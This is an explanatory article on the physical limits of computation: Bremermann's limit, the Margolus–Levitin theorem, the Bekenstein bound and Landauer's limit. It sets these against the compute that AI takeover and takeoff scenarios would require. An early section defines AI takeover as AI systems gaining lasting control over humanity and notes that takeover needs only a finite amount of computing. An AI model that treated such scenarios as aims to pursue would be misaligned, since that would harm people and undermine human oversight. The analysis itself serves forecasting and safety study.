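# The ultimate physical limits of computation compared with what AI takeover scenarios require

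## What is being compared, and in what units?

A computer takes up space, holds energy and gives off heat, so the laws of physics limit how fast it can work, how much it can store and how little energy each step can use. Physicists have been calculating these limits since the early 1960s. Bremermann's limit and the Margolus–Levitin theorem apply to speed, the Bekenstein bound to memory, and Landauer's limit to energy. Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have described how AI systems might take control from humanity or improve themselves at a runaway pace. The more precisely specified scenarios require definite amounts of computing, electrical power and speed, which can be compared with the physical limits. The headroom is the factor between a requirement and the corresponding limit.

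People have drawn opposite conclusions from the physical limits on computation. Some argue that these limits make runaway AI impossible, others that they are so high that AI can far outstrip us. In a 2016 paper, the computer scientist Toby Walsh included fundamental limits among six reasons to doubt a runaway. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that the limits may be too far off to make a difference. More recently, in a December 2025 blog post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers appealed to the physical reality of computation to argue against forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

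Such limits appeal to both camps partly because they need no comparison with past technologies. Forecasts that extend a trend often miss. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, recalls in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) that the chip industry's own consensus once put processors of a certain generation at 10 gigahertz (ten billion clock ticks per second), but they came out at 3 to 4. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) instead starts from constants that will constrain computers whatever they look like in a hundred years: the speed of light, Planck's constant (which sets the scale of quantum effects) and the constant of gravitation. From these, plus Boltzmann's constant to translate between information and heat, Lloyd derives the most that one kilogram of matter in one litre could compute. Because this limit is so general, it comes with no date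 and no building instructions, and Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach it.

### Bits, FLOP, joules and watts

A bit is a 0 or a 1. Anything with two distinguishable states can store one bit, and *m* of them together have 2^*m* states and store *m* bits. Memory in bits is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states.

A bit operation is one elementary logical step on bits, and the device that performs it is a logic gate. NOT turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. FANOUT copies a bit. Lloyd notes that these three operations can be combined to carry out any rule that turns strings of bits into other bits. This is why physicists state their speed limits in bit operations, whatever the computer is used for.

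People who build AI count in FLOP instead. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which are the computer's form of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits scaled by a power of a fixed base. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the unit slightly more broadly to include "any mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computing, such as the total used to train a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a rate.

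Energy also has one unit for amounts and another for rates. A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, and a watt is one joule per second. A chip's efficiency is usually measured in FLOP per joule.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, is a common yardstick. It performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts, which works out to about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. On that estimate, a single chip already has enough computing power to match one brain. The estimate is uncertain, and other methods give quite different answers.

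Numbers like these are easiest to compare by their exponents. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^18 is three orders of magnitude larger than 10^15. An error of a factor of two or three, which would be serious in most engineering, makes little difference on this scale.

### Why one FLOP costs about a thousand bit operations

To compare the physical limit on computation with the computation an AI developer needs, one has to convert FLOP into bit operations by counting the logic gates in a multiplier.

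The schoolbook method for multiplying eleven by thirteen works the same way in binary (1011 × 1101) as in decimal. You write one row for each digit of the second number, shift each row one place further left, and add the rows. Each entry in a row is the product of one digit from each number, and an AND gate computes that product for zeros and ones. Multiplying four digits by four digits therefore takes 16 AND gates. Adding the rows takes circuits called full adders, which sum three bits, and half adders, which sum two. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, count 8 full adders and 4 half adders for this circuit. A full adder has five elementary gates and a half adder has two, so the total is 16 + 8 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 64 gates.

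Multiplying two very short numbers takes sixty-four gates. For numbers of *n* bits, the same layout needs *n*² AND gates, *n*(*n* − 2) full adders and *n* half adders, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the count. Designers also have cleverer layouts. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) lists gate counts for five common designs, and the table compares the lowest and highest with the schoolbook count.

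| Width of the numbers | Schoolbook layout | Leanest design (Hamerly and colleagues) | Largest design (Hamerly and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 320 | 33 | 384 |
| 16 bits | 1,408 | 221 | 1,536 |
| 32 bits | 5,888 | 1,077 | 6,144 |
| 64 bits | 24,064 | 4,709 | 24,576 |

The low figures are somewhat doubtful. The smallest 8-bit multiplier on the list supposedly contains 168 transistors, but Ho and colleagues, who were looking for a minimum, allow 300 for a 4-bit multiplier. The high figures agree well with the schoolbook count.

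A floating-point multiplication also involves more steps than an integer multiplication. The standard 16-bit format has only 11 binary digits to multiply, which takes 638 gates in the schoolbook layout, but the circuit must also add the exponents, round the result and put it back into standard form. About a thousand gates in all is a reasonable guess. Hamerly and colleagues use the same round number for 32-bit arithmetic, although their own table suggests that it is too low, and *Quantum dynamics for energetic advantage in a charge-based classical full-adder* (2022) gives a figure of up to 1,000 single-bit operations per FLOP, with the caveat that it depends heavily on the processor.

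Dividing a real chip's transistors by the operations it completes per clock cycle also gives an upper estimate of the gates per FLOP. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, which Ho and colleagues calculate is about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle. They assume that at least a third of the circuitry serves such operations. At the five or six transistors per gate of their small multiplier, that third is about 8,500 gates per FLOP. Much of this is control logic and other overhead, and only about a tenth of the transistors in a working chip switch in any one cycle.

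A thousand is a reasonable figure for 16-bit arithmetic, probably accurate to within a factor of ten. It is about six times too low for a schoolbook 32-bit multiplier and about fifteen times too high for a 4-bit one. The overestimate matters more because AI developers have been moving to shorter numbers for their speed and lower cost.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use a far lower conversion of about 10 bits per FLOP, because they count bits erased. An 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits, and they add a couple more for intermediate steps. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a similar rule: a FLOP at a precision of *N* bits loses between *N* and *N* log *N* bits, or 8 to 24 for 8-bit numbers. An ideal circuit might lose this few, but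 ordinary circuits lose information at gate after gate, which is why Hamerly and colleagues count all thousand.

For speed, then, the figure to use is 1,000 bit operations per FLOP, which puts an H100 at about 10^18 bit operations per second. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter is above 10^50, so the gap is enormous whichever gate count is used. The choice matters more for energy, because present chips use only about five to seven orders of magnitude more than the minimum needed to erase a bit, and the difference between 10 and 1,000 bits per FLOP accounts for two of those orders.

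### Fundamental physics, the cost of erasure, and engineering

Some limits on computing follow from the speed of light, quantum mechanics and gravity, and getting past them would take new physics. They apply to any computer, whether it uses silicon, light, living tissue or something not yet invented.

Physics also sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Markov counts this minimum, called Landauer's limit, among the fundamental limits, but it applies only to computations that erase information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate that returns 0. Its inputs may have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which. Lloyd explains that the lost information ends up in the microscopic motion of molecules, as heat. A NOT gate loses no information, since its output reveals its input, so the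 limit doesn't apply to it. Reversible computing extends this to whole computations by never erasing anything. Escaping Landauer's limit would therefore take a different way of computing, which is difficult but breaks no law of nature.

Engineering limits apply to particular machines and the industry that supports them. Ho and colleagues estimate that today's type of chip, known as CMOS, could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than it was in 2023 before reaching its limit. Their estimate assumes 4-bit numbers and circuits that lose the energy of each switch as heat, and its inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, puts the remaining improvement at only about a factor of 10. That figure is for the low-level efficiency of devices, while Ho and colleagues' is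 for whole arithmetic operations, which may explain part of the difference. On either estimate, the limit is close. Computing is also limited by the power stations that supply the chips and the factories that make them, both of which take years to build.

Engineering limits have been broken before, and Markov comments on one such case that "some limits are formulated to be broken". A lens blurs the light it focuses by an amount that depends on the wavelength, and by the textbook formula the chip industry's 193-nanometre lasers should not have been able to print 65-nanometre features. Chipmakers still used them for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations, by computing distorted masks whose blurred image came out right. The law of optics still held, but the minimum transistor size inferred from it was wrong.

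### When a limit binds

A limit is binding if it changes what happens by stopping a process that would otherwise pass it. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because the chip would have produced so much heat in such a small space that it would have been awkward to cool. Other makers also stopped pursuing higher clock speeds, and the industry began putting several slower processors on one chip. Heat was a binding limit in this case because computers of the following decade would have been designed differently without it.

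By Markov's account, Lloyd's bound would let Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continue for 150 years, and the physicist Lawrence Krauss's bound would let it continue for 600. The industry's own roadmap at the time gave it 10 to 20. Markov calls such results "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". The bounds are true but irrelevant to any chip designer now alive, because they rule out only performance above a very distant limit.

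A physical limit can constrain one process but not another, and people often confuse two processes involving AI, takeover and takeoff. A takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Either could happen without the other. A takeoff might leave humans in charge, and AI systems that had stopped improving might still take over if they were already capable enough and people had given them enough access.

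A takeover needs a finite amount of computing, power and speed, and once the AI systems have that much, higher physical limits don't affect the outcome. A takeoff has no such threshold. Davidson and colleagues describe three loops that could drive one, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or (with robots) builds more of them. All three raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better software. Each loop must level off somewhere, although simple models of them show progress growing to infinity. Davidson and colleagues add that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

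## How fast can matter compute?

The oldest physical limit on computing is a limit on speed. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. The mass includes the power supply, and processing a bit means sending it along a channel inside the machine, such as the connection between the memory and the arithmetic unit. Bremermann wanted to know whether faster machines alone would ever be enough to master problems such as chess, where the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

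Bremermann's argument is flawed, but a 1998 theorem gives nearly the same limit. Physicists still disagree about which computations the theorem covers.

### Bremermann's argument

A machine can only act on information that has some physical form. John von Neumann used the word "markers" for the physical quantities that carry information, such as a hole in a paper tape or the magnetic state of a small iron ring. Bremermann used energy levels as the markers. If a device can tell two levels apart only when they differ by at least ΔE, that minimum difference limits how many bits a given amount of energy can represent.

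The number of bits that an energy of 8ΔE can represent depends on how it is divided among markers. A single marker could sit at any of nine levels, from 0 to 8ΔE, and would hold log₂ 9 bits, or about 3.2. Two markers with up to 4ΔE each have five levels apiece and hold about 4.6 bits in total. Eight markers, each at either 0 or ΔE, hold 8 bits, the most that any division allows. An energy *E* can therefore represent at most *E*/ΔE bits at a time.

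By Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², a gram of matter has at most 9 × 10^13 joules of energy. To find the smallest usable energy difference, ΔE, Bremermann used Heisenberg's uncertainty relation in the form ΔE Δt ≥ *h*, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. He took Δt to be the duration of the measurement, so a shorter measurement can distinguish only larger energy steps. In a time Δt, the machine can distinguish steps no smaller than *h*/Δt, so it reads at most *mc*²Δt/*h* bits. Dividing by Δt gives a maximum rate of *mc*²/*h* bits per second.

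For one gram this comes to 1.36 × 10^47 bits per second. Bremermann rounded *c*² up to get 1.5 × 10^47, then rounded again to 2 × 10^47. Rounding up is safe because the figure is meant as an upper limit. He considered the estimate generous because some of the mass has to serve as measuring apparatus and because reliable computing needs redundancy. He also admitted that the argument "does not penetrate all the ramifications of the problem", so he called the result a conjecture.

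### The flaw, and what survives it

The problem is what Δt means. Heisenberg proposed uncertainty relations for energy and time and for position and momentum in 1927, supporting both with plausibility arguments. Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, recount that physicists soon proved the position–momentum relation but took almost twenty years to make sense of the energy–time one. Time, unlike position, is generally not a measurable property of a particle. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm eventually found a sound version, in which a system with an energy spread of ΔE needs a time of at least *h*/(4ΔE) to change into a state that a measurement can distinguish from the original with certainty.

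That describes how fast a system changes, but it doesn't determine how fast someone can measure it. Bremermann's argument depends on the idea that measuring an energy to an accuracy of ΔE must take a time Δt, which, as Lloyd notes, Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm refuted. Critics also objected that Bremermann had overlooked degeneracy, in which several different states share the same energy.

In later papers Bremermann derived a similar limit from Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy communication channel, but this derivation also drew criticism. Bekenstein and Schiffer, in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, report two objections. Shannon's formula is classical, so it is an odd basis for a quantum limit, and Bremermann equated the noise in the channel with quantum uncertainty for reasons that nobody found clear. Deffner (2020), in *Quantum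 speed limits and the maximal rate of information production*, calls this last step "rather cavalier" and derives a bound of the same general kind from modern results on the speed of quantum systems.

Bremermann's rate has held up better than his argument for it. Bekenstein and Schiffer give a different proof for signals with a fixed energy. A signal that lasts for a time τ consists of quanta, such as photons, whose energies are at least *h*/τ. An energy *E* is therefore enough for at most *E*τ/*h* quanta, and quanta with that total energy can be arranged in at most 2 to the power *E*τ/*h* ways. The signal therefore carries at most *E*τ/*h* bits, a rate of *E*/*h*. With *E* = *mc*², this is exactly Bremermann's rate. The proof treats the signal as periodic and covers only communication. A computer does more than send messages, so a limit on computing needs an argument about changes of state.

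### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Margolus and Levitin supplied that argument in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). They asked how soon a system can reach a state fully distinguishable from its present one, given only its average energy. Their proof is about a page long and uses little more than sines and cosines.

A quantum system can be in a superposition of states with different energies *E*₀, *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. The lowest of these, the ground-state energy, is set to zero. A measurement would find the energy *E*ₙ with probability *p*ₙ. The probabilities add up to 1, and the average energy is *E* = Σ *p*ₙ*E*ₙ.

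These probabilities stay the same while the system is left alone, but each component also has a phase, which you can picture as the hand of a clock. The hand turns at a speed proportional to the component's energy, so after a time *t* the hand of component *n* has turned through the angle *x*ₙ = 2π*E*ₙ*t*/*h*, while the hand of the ground state does not move.

The overlap between the system's first state and its state at time *t* is the average of all these hands, each weighted by its probability. At the start they all point the same way and the overlap is 1. If they later cancel out completely, the overlap is 0. Physicists call two such states orthogonal, and a suitable measurement can always tell them apart, just as it can tell a 0 from a 1. For the hands to cancel, their average has to vanish both horizontally and vertically:

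Σ *p*ₙ cos *x*ₙ = 0 and Σ *p*ₙ sin *x*ₙ = 0.

Margolus and Levitin now use an inequality that holds for every *x* ≥ 0:

cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*).

Subtracting the right side from the left confirms the inequality. The difference is zero at *x* = 0, rises, falls back to zero at *x* = π, and is positive after that, because the term (2/π)*x* keeps growing while the sine and cosine only oscillate.

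Apply the inequality to each hand, multiply by *p*ₙ and add everything up:

Σ *p*ₙ cos *x*ₙ ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Σ *p*ₙ*x*ₙ + Σ *p*ₙ sin *x*ₙ).

When the system reaches an orthogonal state, the cosine sum and the sine sum are both zero. The one remaining sum, Σ *p*ₙ*x*ₙ, equals 2π*Et*/*h*. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, or

*t* ≥ *h*/4*E*.

The energy has to be counted from the ground state because the inequality can fail for negative *x*.

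Mandelstam and Tamm's older result has the same form, with the energy spread ΔE in place of the average energy *E*, but it can't limit the speed of computation on its own. A system with a small chance of having an enormous energy can have an arbitrarily large spread while its average stays modest. The minimum time *h*/4ΔE then approaches zero, but *h*/4*E* does not.

### How tight the limit is

A system with equal chances of having energy 0 and energy 2*E*, and so an average energy of *E*, reaches the limit exactly. The hand for energy 0 stands still while the other makes half a turn in a time *h*/4*E*, so they end up pointing in opposite directions and cancel. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that no essentially different state reaches the limit. The inequality becomes an equality only at *x* = 0 and *x* = π, so every hand must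 have made either no turn or exactly half a turn, which allows only two energies. Other states can come arbitrarily close to the limit if their energy spread exceeds their average energy. If the spread is smaller than the average, Mandelstam and Tamm's bound is stricter, and states can approach that instead.

Accepting a small risk of confusing the two states reduces the minimum time only slightly. Cottrell and Montero (2017) show in *Complexity Is Simple!* that reducing the overlap to a small value ε takes at least (1 − 1.19ε) times as long as the minimum for reducing it to zero. With an overlap of 0.1, which means mistaking one state for the other about 1% of the time, the minimum is only 12% shorter.

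Recent results refine the theorem without loosening it. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that attains the limit, including those with random noise. A system never attains it if the noise gives every possible state some probability. *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (2026) uses the average energy to bound how far the expected value of a measured quantity can change, even when the system never reaches an orthogonal state.

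### Why long computations run at half the rate

The limit *h*/4*E* allows 4*E*/*h* changes per second only for a system that flips back and forth between two states. A long computation has to keep moving to new states, which takes more energy for the same speed.

Suppose that a system runs through *N* mutually orthogonal states at an even pace and returns to its starting point after a time *T*. Every hand must then complete a whole number of turns in the time *T*, so the energies have to be multiples of *h*/*T*. The system also needs at least *N* different energies, because a superposition of fewer can't produce *N* orthogonal states. The cheapest choice is to use 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *N* − 1 times *h*/*T*, all equally likely. Their average is (*N* − 1)*h*/2*T*. Since each step lasts *T*/*N*, the shortest possible step is

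*t* = ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × *h*/2*E*.

The minimum time per step is *h*/4*E* for two states, *h*/3*E* for three, and within 1% of *h*/2*E* for a hundred. Margolus and Levitin show that an ordinary large object, whose energy levels are unevenly spaced, can also pass through a long series of very nearly orthogonal states at about *h*/2*E* per step, if each level has a probability proportional to the gap above it.

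The rate for a long computation is therefore 2*E*/*h*, or about 3 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule. At that rate, the whole energy of a kilogram, *mc*², allows 2.7 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd's figure for a kilogram is 5.4 × 10^50, because he uses the faster rate of 4*E*/*h*, which applies to simple gates such as NOT. Bremermann's limit, *mc*²/*h*, is 1.4 × 10^50. The three limits count slightly different things but agree to within a factor of four, which hardly matters for numbers this large.

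In all these formulas, *E* is the energy the system holds, not energy it uses up, so the theorem applies even to a computer that wastes no energy. The limit of 3 × 10^33 operations per second per joule is therefore a different quantity from a chip's efficiency in FLOP per joule, which is the number of operations it performs for each joule of electricity turned into heat.

Margolus and Levitin measure a system's energy and count its changes of state from the point of view of someone moving along with it. Otherwise, an atom flying past you would count as computing because it passes through a series of distinguishable positions, even if it never changed internally.

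### Splitting the energy among processors

Using many processors at once does not get round the limit, because the maximum rate is proportional to energy. A joule in a single processor allows 3 × 10^33 operations per second. If the joule is split equally among a thousand processors, each has a millijoule, which allows 3 × 10^30 operations per second, so the total is the same. An uneven split also gives the same total.

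How a computer's energy is divided among its gates affects which problems it suits. Lloyd explains that concentrating the energy in a few gates makes each one fast, which helps when each step depends on the one before. Spreading it across many gates makes each one slow but suits work that can be split into independent parts.

### How real machines compare

Ordinary computers fall far short of the limit, even without counting the energy in their mass. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) attributes this to logic gates that each move millions of electrons to do what a single particle could do in principle. Quantum computers reach the limit if *E* includes only the energy of the interactions that drive their gates. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) applies the limit in reverse, using a quantum computer's fastest gate times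 to calculate the least energy that its hidden controls must supply. The Margolus–Levitin proof assumes constant forces on the system, but control pulses vary, so for such gates the paper relies on Mandelstam and Tamm's bound, which still holds for the energy spread averaged over time.

Adding energy to a conventional computer also speeds it up less than the theorem allows. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, compares a computer to a puck that slides along a track and triggers a gate each time it covers its own length. The puck's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the gate rate takes four times the energy. Woods proves that, for a run of fixed length, the same relation holds for any computer whose control system behaves classically. A computer with a quantum control system can come close to doubling its speed when its power doubles, even when running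 ordinary programs on ordinary bits. So far such a machine exists only as a mathematical construction. If nobody builds one, the gap between real computers and the limit will widen as computers use more power.

### Jordan's counterexample

The theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. It limits computing speed only if every operation involves such a change. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a computer for which this condition is false.

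The design goes back to Richard Feynman. The machine has one set of qubits (quantum bits) that holds the data and a row of qubits that acts as a clock. Exactly one clock qubit is a 1, and this 1 can hop along the row. Each hop forwards applies the next gate to the data, and each hop backwards undoes the most recent gate, so the position of the 1 always matches the number of gates completed.

Jordan starts the clock in a superposition, with the 1 spread like a wave over about *G* positions, where *G* is the number of gates in the program. He adds *G* idle steps before the real gates, so that the program isn't partly finished at the outset, and another *G* after them. The wave begins over the first idle block, moves across the real gates and ends over the last idle block. On the way the machine passes through roughly three orthogonal states, at the start, middle and end. The number is the same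 for a program with a billion gates, so the theorem requires only about as much time as flipping a bit or two.

Such a broad, smooth wave also has very little energy, and the ratio of computing speed to energy grows in proportion to *G*. The gates still act in order, even though the timing of each one is highly uncertain, because the data always correspond to the clock's position. Gate 500, for example, can't act before gate 499. A real wave also spreads out as it travels, so Jordan works through an example with longer idle blocks. In that example, a reading at the end has at least an 88% chance of showing that all the gates are done.

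Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives a simpler case that needs only one qubit. Given a long string of zeros and ones, the task is to divide the number of ones by 200 and name one of the two numbers 0 and 100 that is *not* the remainder. A conventional machine has to keep count, flipping at least one bit of memory each time a 1 arrives. Sinitsyn proposes turning a qubit by a hundredth of a half-turn instead. At the same speed, this takes a hundredth of the energy, because the qubit moves only a hundredth of the way to an orthogonal state. Remainders of 0 and 100 leave the qubit in opposite positions, so one measurement at the end rules out one of them. However, small errors in the angle add up, and Sinitsyn estimates that the best trapped-ion qubits of the time could handle about 10,000 digits with a 10% chance of error.

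### What the theorem still covers

Cottrell and Montero explain that Lloyd's bound applies to gates that carry each state to an orthogonal one, as conventional logic does when it turns a definite 0 into a definite 1. They know of no useful bound for gates that barely change the state. Today's AI chips hold definite bits at every step, so Lloyd's bound applies to them in full. But the bound depends on the method of computing rather than the problem being solved, since Jordan's machine could in principle run the same program without being subject to it.

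It is unclear whether anyone could build Jordan's machine. Its speed is unlimited only relative to its energy. If the forces between the qubits have a fixed strength, a machine with a longer program needs less energy but runs no faster. Making it faster at a fixed energy would take forces that grow with the length of the program, and Jordan leaves open whether capping those forces would bring back a limit on speed. He also doesn't know whether the machine could tolerate noise and imperfect parts. Sinitsyn argues that the comparison with a conventional computer may be unfair as long as nobody knows how much energy error correction would take. In the basic design, the clock also needs about as many qubits as the program has gates.

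Jordan thinks computing speed is probably limited, but argues that deriving a limit requires further assumptions about how densely a machine can pack its qubits and how fast signals can travel between them. A gate that acts on two qubits takes at least as long as a signal takes to travel between them. W. W. Bledsoe had a similar idea when Bremermann told him of the conjecture in 1960. Bledsoe combined Bremermann's rate with the speed of light and the density of matter on Earth, and calculated that no computer could fetch a bit from memory in less than about 10^-20 seconds.

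Jordan's two assumptions limit how fast ordinary matter can compute. Neighbouring atoms in silicon are about 2.4 × 10^-10 metres apart, a distance light crosses in 8 × 10^-19 seconds. A kilogram of silicon has about 2 × 10^25 atoms. If each held one qubit and they all worked in neighbouring pairs, the kilogram could perform about 10^43 gates per second, however little energy each gate took. That is more than seven orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure and 25 orders of magnitude above an H100. The limit would be higher for matter much denser than silicon. Jordan mentions the Bekenstein bound as perhaps the most fundamental limit on how densely qubits can be packed, but doubts that one can simply insert it into this calculation, because distance itself may become unclear where quantum mechanics and gravity meet.

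## How much can matter store, and what is the "ultimate laptop"?

The Bekenstein bound is a limit on memory, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. It applies to a ball of radius *R* with a total energy *E*, counting the energy of its mass. The number of bits *I* that the ball can hold obeys

*I* ≤ 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2),

where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A kilogram of matter has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules and a one-litre ball has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so a kilogram in a litre can hold at most about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. For comparison, Bekenstein (2001), in *Limitations on Quantum Information from Black Hole Physics*, puts all the books in the Library of Congress at 10^15 bits.

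The bound also sets a minimum mass for any amount of information. An AI model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each, stored in the same litre, must weigh at least 5 × 10^-30 kilograms, the mass of five or six electrons. According to Bekenstein and Schiffer, the bound also limits communication, since information can't leave the ball faster than light. Dividing the bound by the time light takes to cross the ball cancels the radius, so the resulting rate depends only on the energy, as Bremermann's does.

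The bound began as a limit on entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. A system with *W* possible arrangements has an entropy of *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and can store log₂ *W* bits, so a limit on entropy is also a limit on memory. The count depends on the level of detail. In Bekenstein's example, a chemist counts the arrangements of the atoms in a piece of iron, while an engineer who uses the iron for magnetic tape counts far fewer states because they treat many atomic states as a single state of a magnetic domain. The bound applies at the deepest level, that of quarks and electrons, so it holds for any storage technology.

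### The black-hole argument

The second law of thermodynamics is that total entropy never decreases. Anything that falls into a black hole takes its entropy out of sight, which seems to violate this law. Bekenstein proposed that a black hole has entropy proportional to its surface area, and that the sum of this entropy and the entropy outside never decreases. *The Bekenstein Bound* (Page, 2018) recounts that Stephen Hawking confirmed the idea by discovering that black holes give off thermal radiation.

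Bekenstein uses a thought experiment to turn this law into a limit on memory. An object with radius *R*, energy *E* and unknown entropy *S* falls into a black hole a few times larger than itself, so that the hole can swallow it without tearing it apart. The object starts at a distance chosen so that the hole radiates away exactly the energy *E* during the fall. The object's arrival then restores the hole's original mass. The entropy of a black hole without spin or charge depends only on its mass, so the hole's entropy also returns to its starting value.

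The world has now lost the object's entropy and gained the radiation's. By the second law, the gain must be at least as large as the loss. Radiation with energy *E* from a hole at temperature *T* carries an entropy of about 1.5 *E*/*T*. A black hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its radius, and this hole's radius is a few times *R*, so *E*/*T* is proportional to *RE*. The object's entropy therefore can't exceed some constant times *RE*. A larger object can hold more because only a larger hole can absorb it, and a larger hole is colder, so its radiation carries more entropy per joule.

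This quick version gives a constant up to a hundred times too large. Bekenstein's original argument, in which someone slowly lowers the object to the hole and extracts work from its weight, gives the factor of 2π. Critics objected that the surrounding thermal radiation an object would experience while hanging near a black hole would make it buoyant. Bekenstein calculated that the buoyancy changes the 2π only slightly, as long as the object is much larger than ħ*c*/*E*, a length set by quantum mechanics.

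Both versions assume that the object's own gravity is weak, meaning that the object is much larger than the black hole it could collapse into. A kilogram in a litre easily meets this condition, since a one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. A second limit, the holographic bound, also covers objects with strong gravity. It depends only on surface area and allows about 10^69 bits per square metre, or 7 × 10^67 bits for a one-litre ball. For a kilogram of matter in that ball, the Bekenstein bound is stricter by more than 25 orders of magnitude.

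### Counterexamples and a proof

Whether the bound is true depends on how *R*, *E* and *S* are defined, and Page lists many counterexamples. One involves light in a long coaxial cable coiled up inside the ball. The cable gives the light many more low-energy states, so the entropy can exceed the bound by any factor if *E* includes only the energy of the light. Bekenstein generally insisted that *E* include the energy of everything in the system, including the cable. But then it is hard to say where a system ends. The electron in a hydrogen atom has a small chance of being at any distance from the nucleus, so no finite ball contains the whole atom.

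Page also found violations of the bound under a definition that includes all the energy. Suppose a system is almost certainly in its lowest-energy state but has a tiny probability *q* of being in a higher one. As *q* shrinks, the energy falls in proportion to *q*, but the entropy falls more slowly, roughly as *q* ln(1/*q*), so for a small enough *q* the entropy exceeds the bound. In Page's worked example, this happens only if 2π*RE*/ħ*c* is below about 0.0001. For the one-kilogram, one-litre laptop, that quantity is about 10^42, so such violations don't affect it.

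Another objection is the species problem. If nature had more kinds of particle, the same energy could take more forms, and with enough kinds the entropy would exceed the bound. In an example from *Bound states and the Bekenstein bound*, this takes about 30 million kinds, and there is no evidence that nature has anywhere near that many. *How does the entropy/information bound work?* gives two replies. Each kind of particle adds to an empty container's energy, so *E* rises along with the entropy. A world with unlimited kinds of particle may also be physically inconsistent.

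Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, proved a version of the bound. The proof compares a region of space with the same region when empty, using relative entropy, which measures how well an observer can tell two states apart. Relative entropy is never negative. Here it equals an energy term minus the entropy added by the region's contents, so the added entropy can't exceed the energy term. The species problem doesn't arise in this version, but the energy term resembles Bekenstein's *RE* only for certain regions.

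### Which kinds of information the bound limits

In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) note that "information" has several precise meanings and that the Bekenstein bound might hold for some but not others. They therefore regard it as folklore that the bound limits information in general, though physicists often treat it that way. They tested the bound on messages sent from Alice, who is at rest, to Bob, who is constantly accelerating. Alice sends a message by creating a particle of one of several kinds. Because Bob is accelerating, he can observe only part of space, and even empty space appears to him to contain thermal radiation, which acts as noise. The bound on what Bob can learn is the signal's energy divided by the noise's temperature, both as he measures them.

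The channel's capacities for ordinary bits and for qubits both stay within this bound. But if Alice and Bob share entangled particles beforehand, Alice can send far more ordinary bits than the bound allows. Hayden and Wang expected this, because the bound doesn't count the matter that carries the entangled particles.

They also found a genuine violation involving zero-bits, which are a weaker resource than qubits but are less easily destroyed by noise. Zero-bits are enough for tasks such as quantum identification, in which Bob checks whether a quantum message matches a particular candidate but can't recover the message itself. The number of zero-bits Alice can send grows without limit as the number of kinds of particle increases, however strong the noise. The violation disappears if Alice's region and energy are limited too. A computer's memory has to return ordinary bits or qubits, so zero-bits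 don't let it store more of either.

### Lloyd's kilogram

Lloyd calls his one-kilogram, one-litre computer the "ultimate laptop". It would use all its mass and energy for computing to reach the 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second given earlier. *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (Lloyd, 2001) compares the energy in a kilogram of matter to roughly a week's output from all the world's nuclear power plants.

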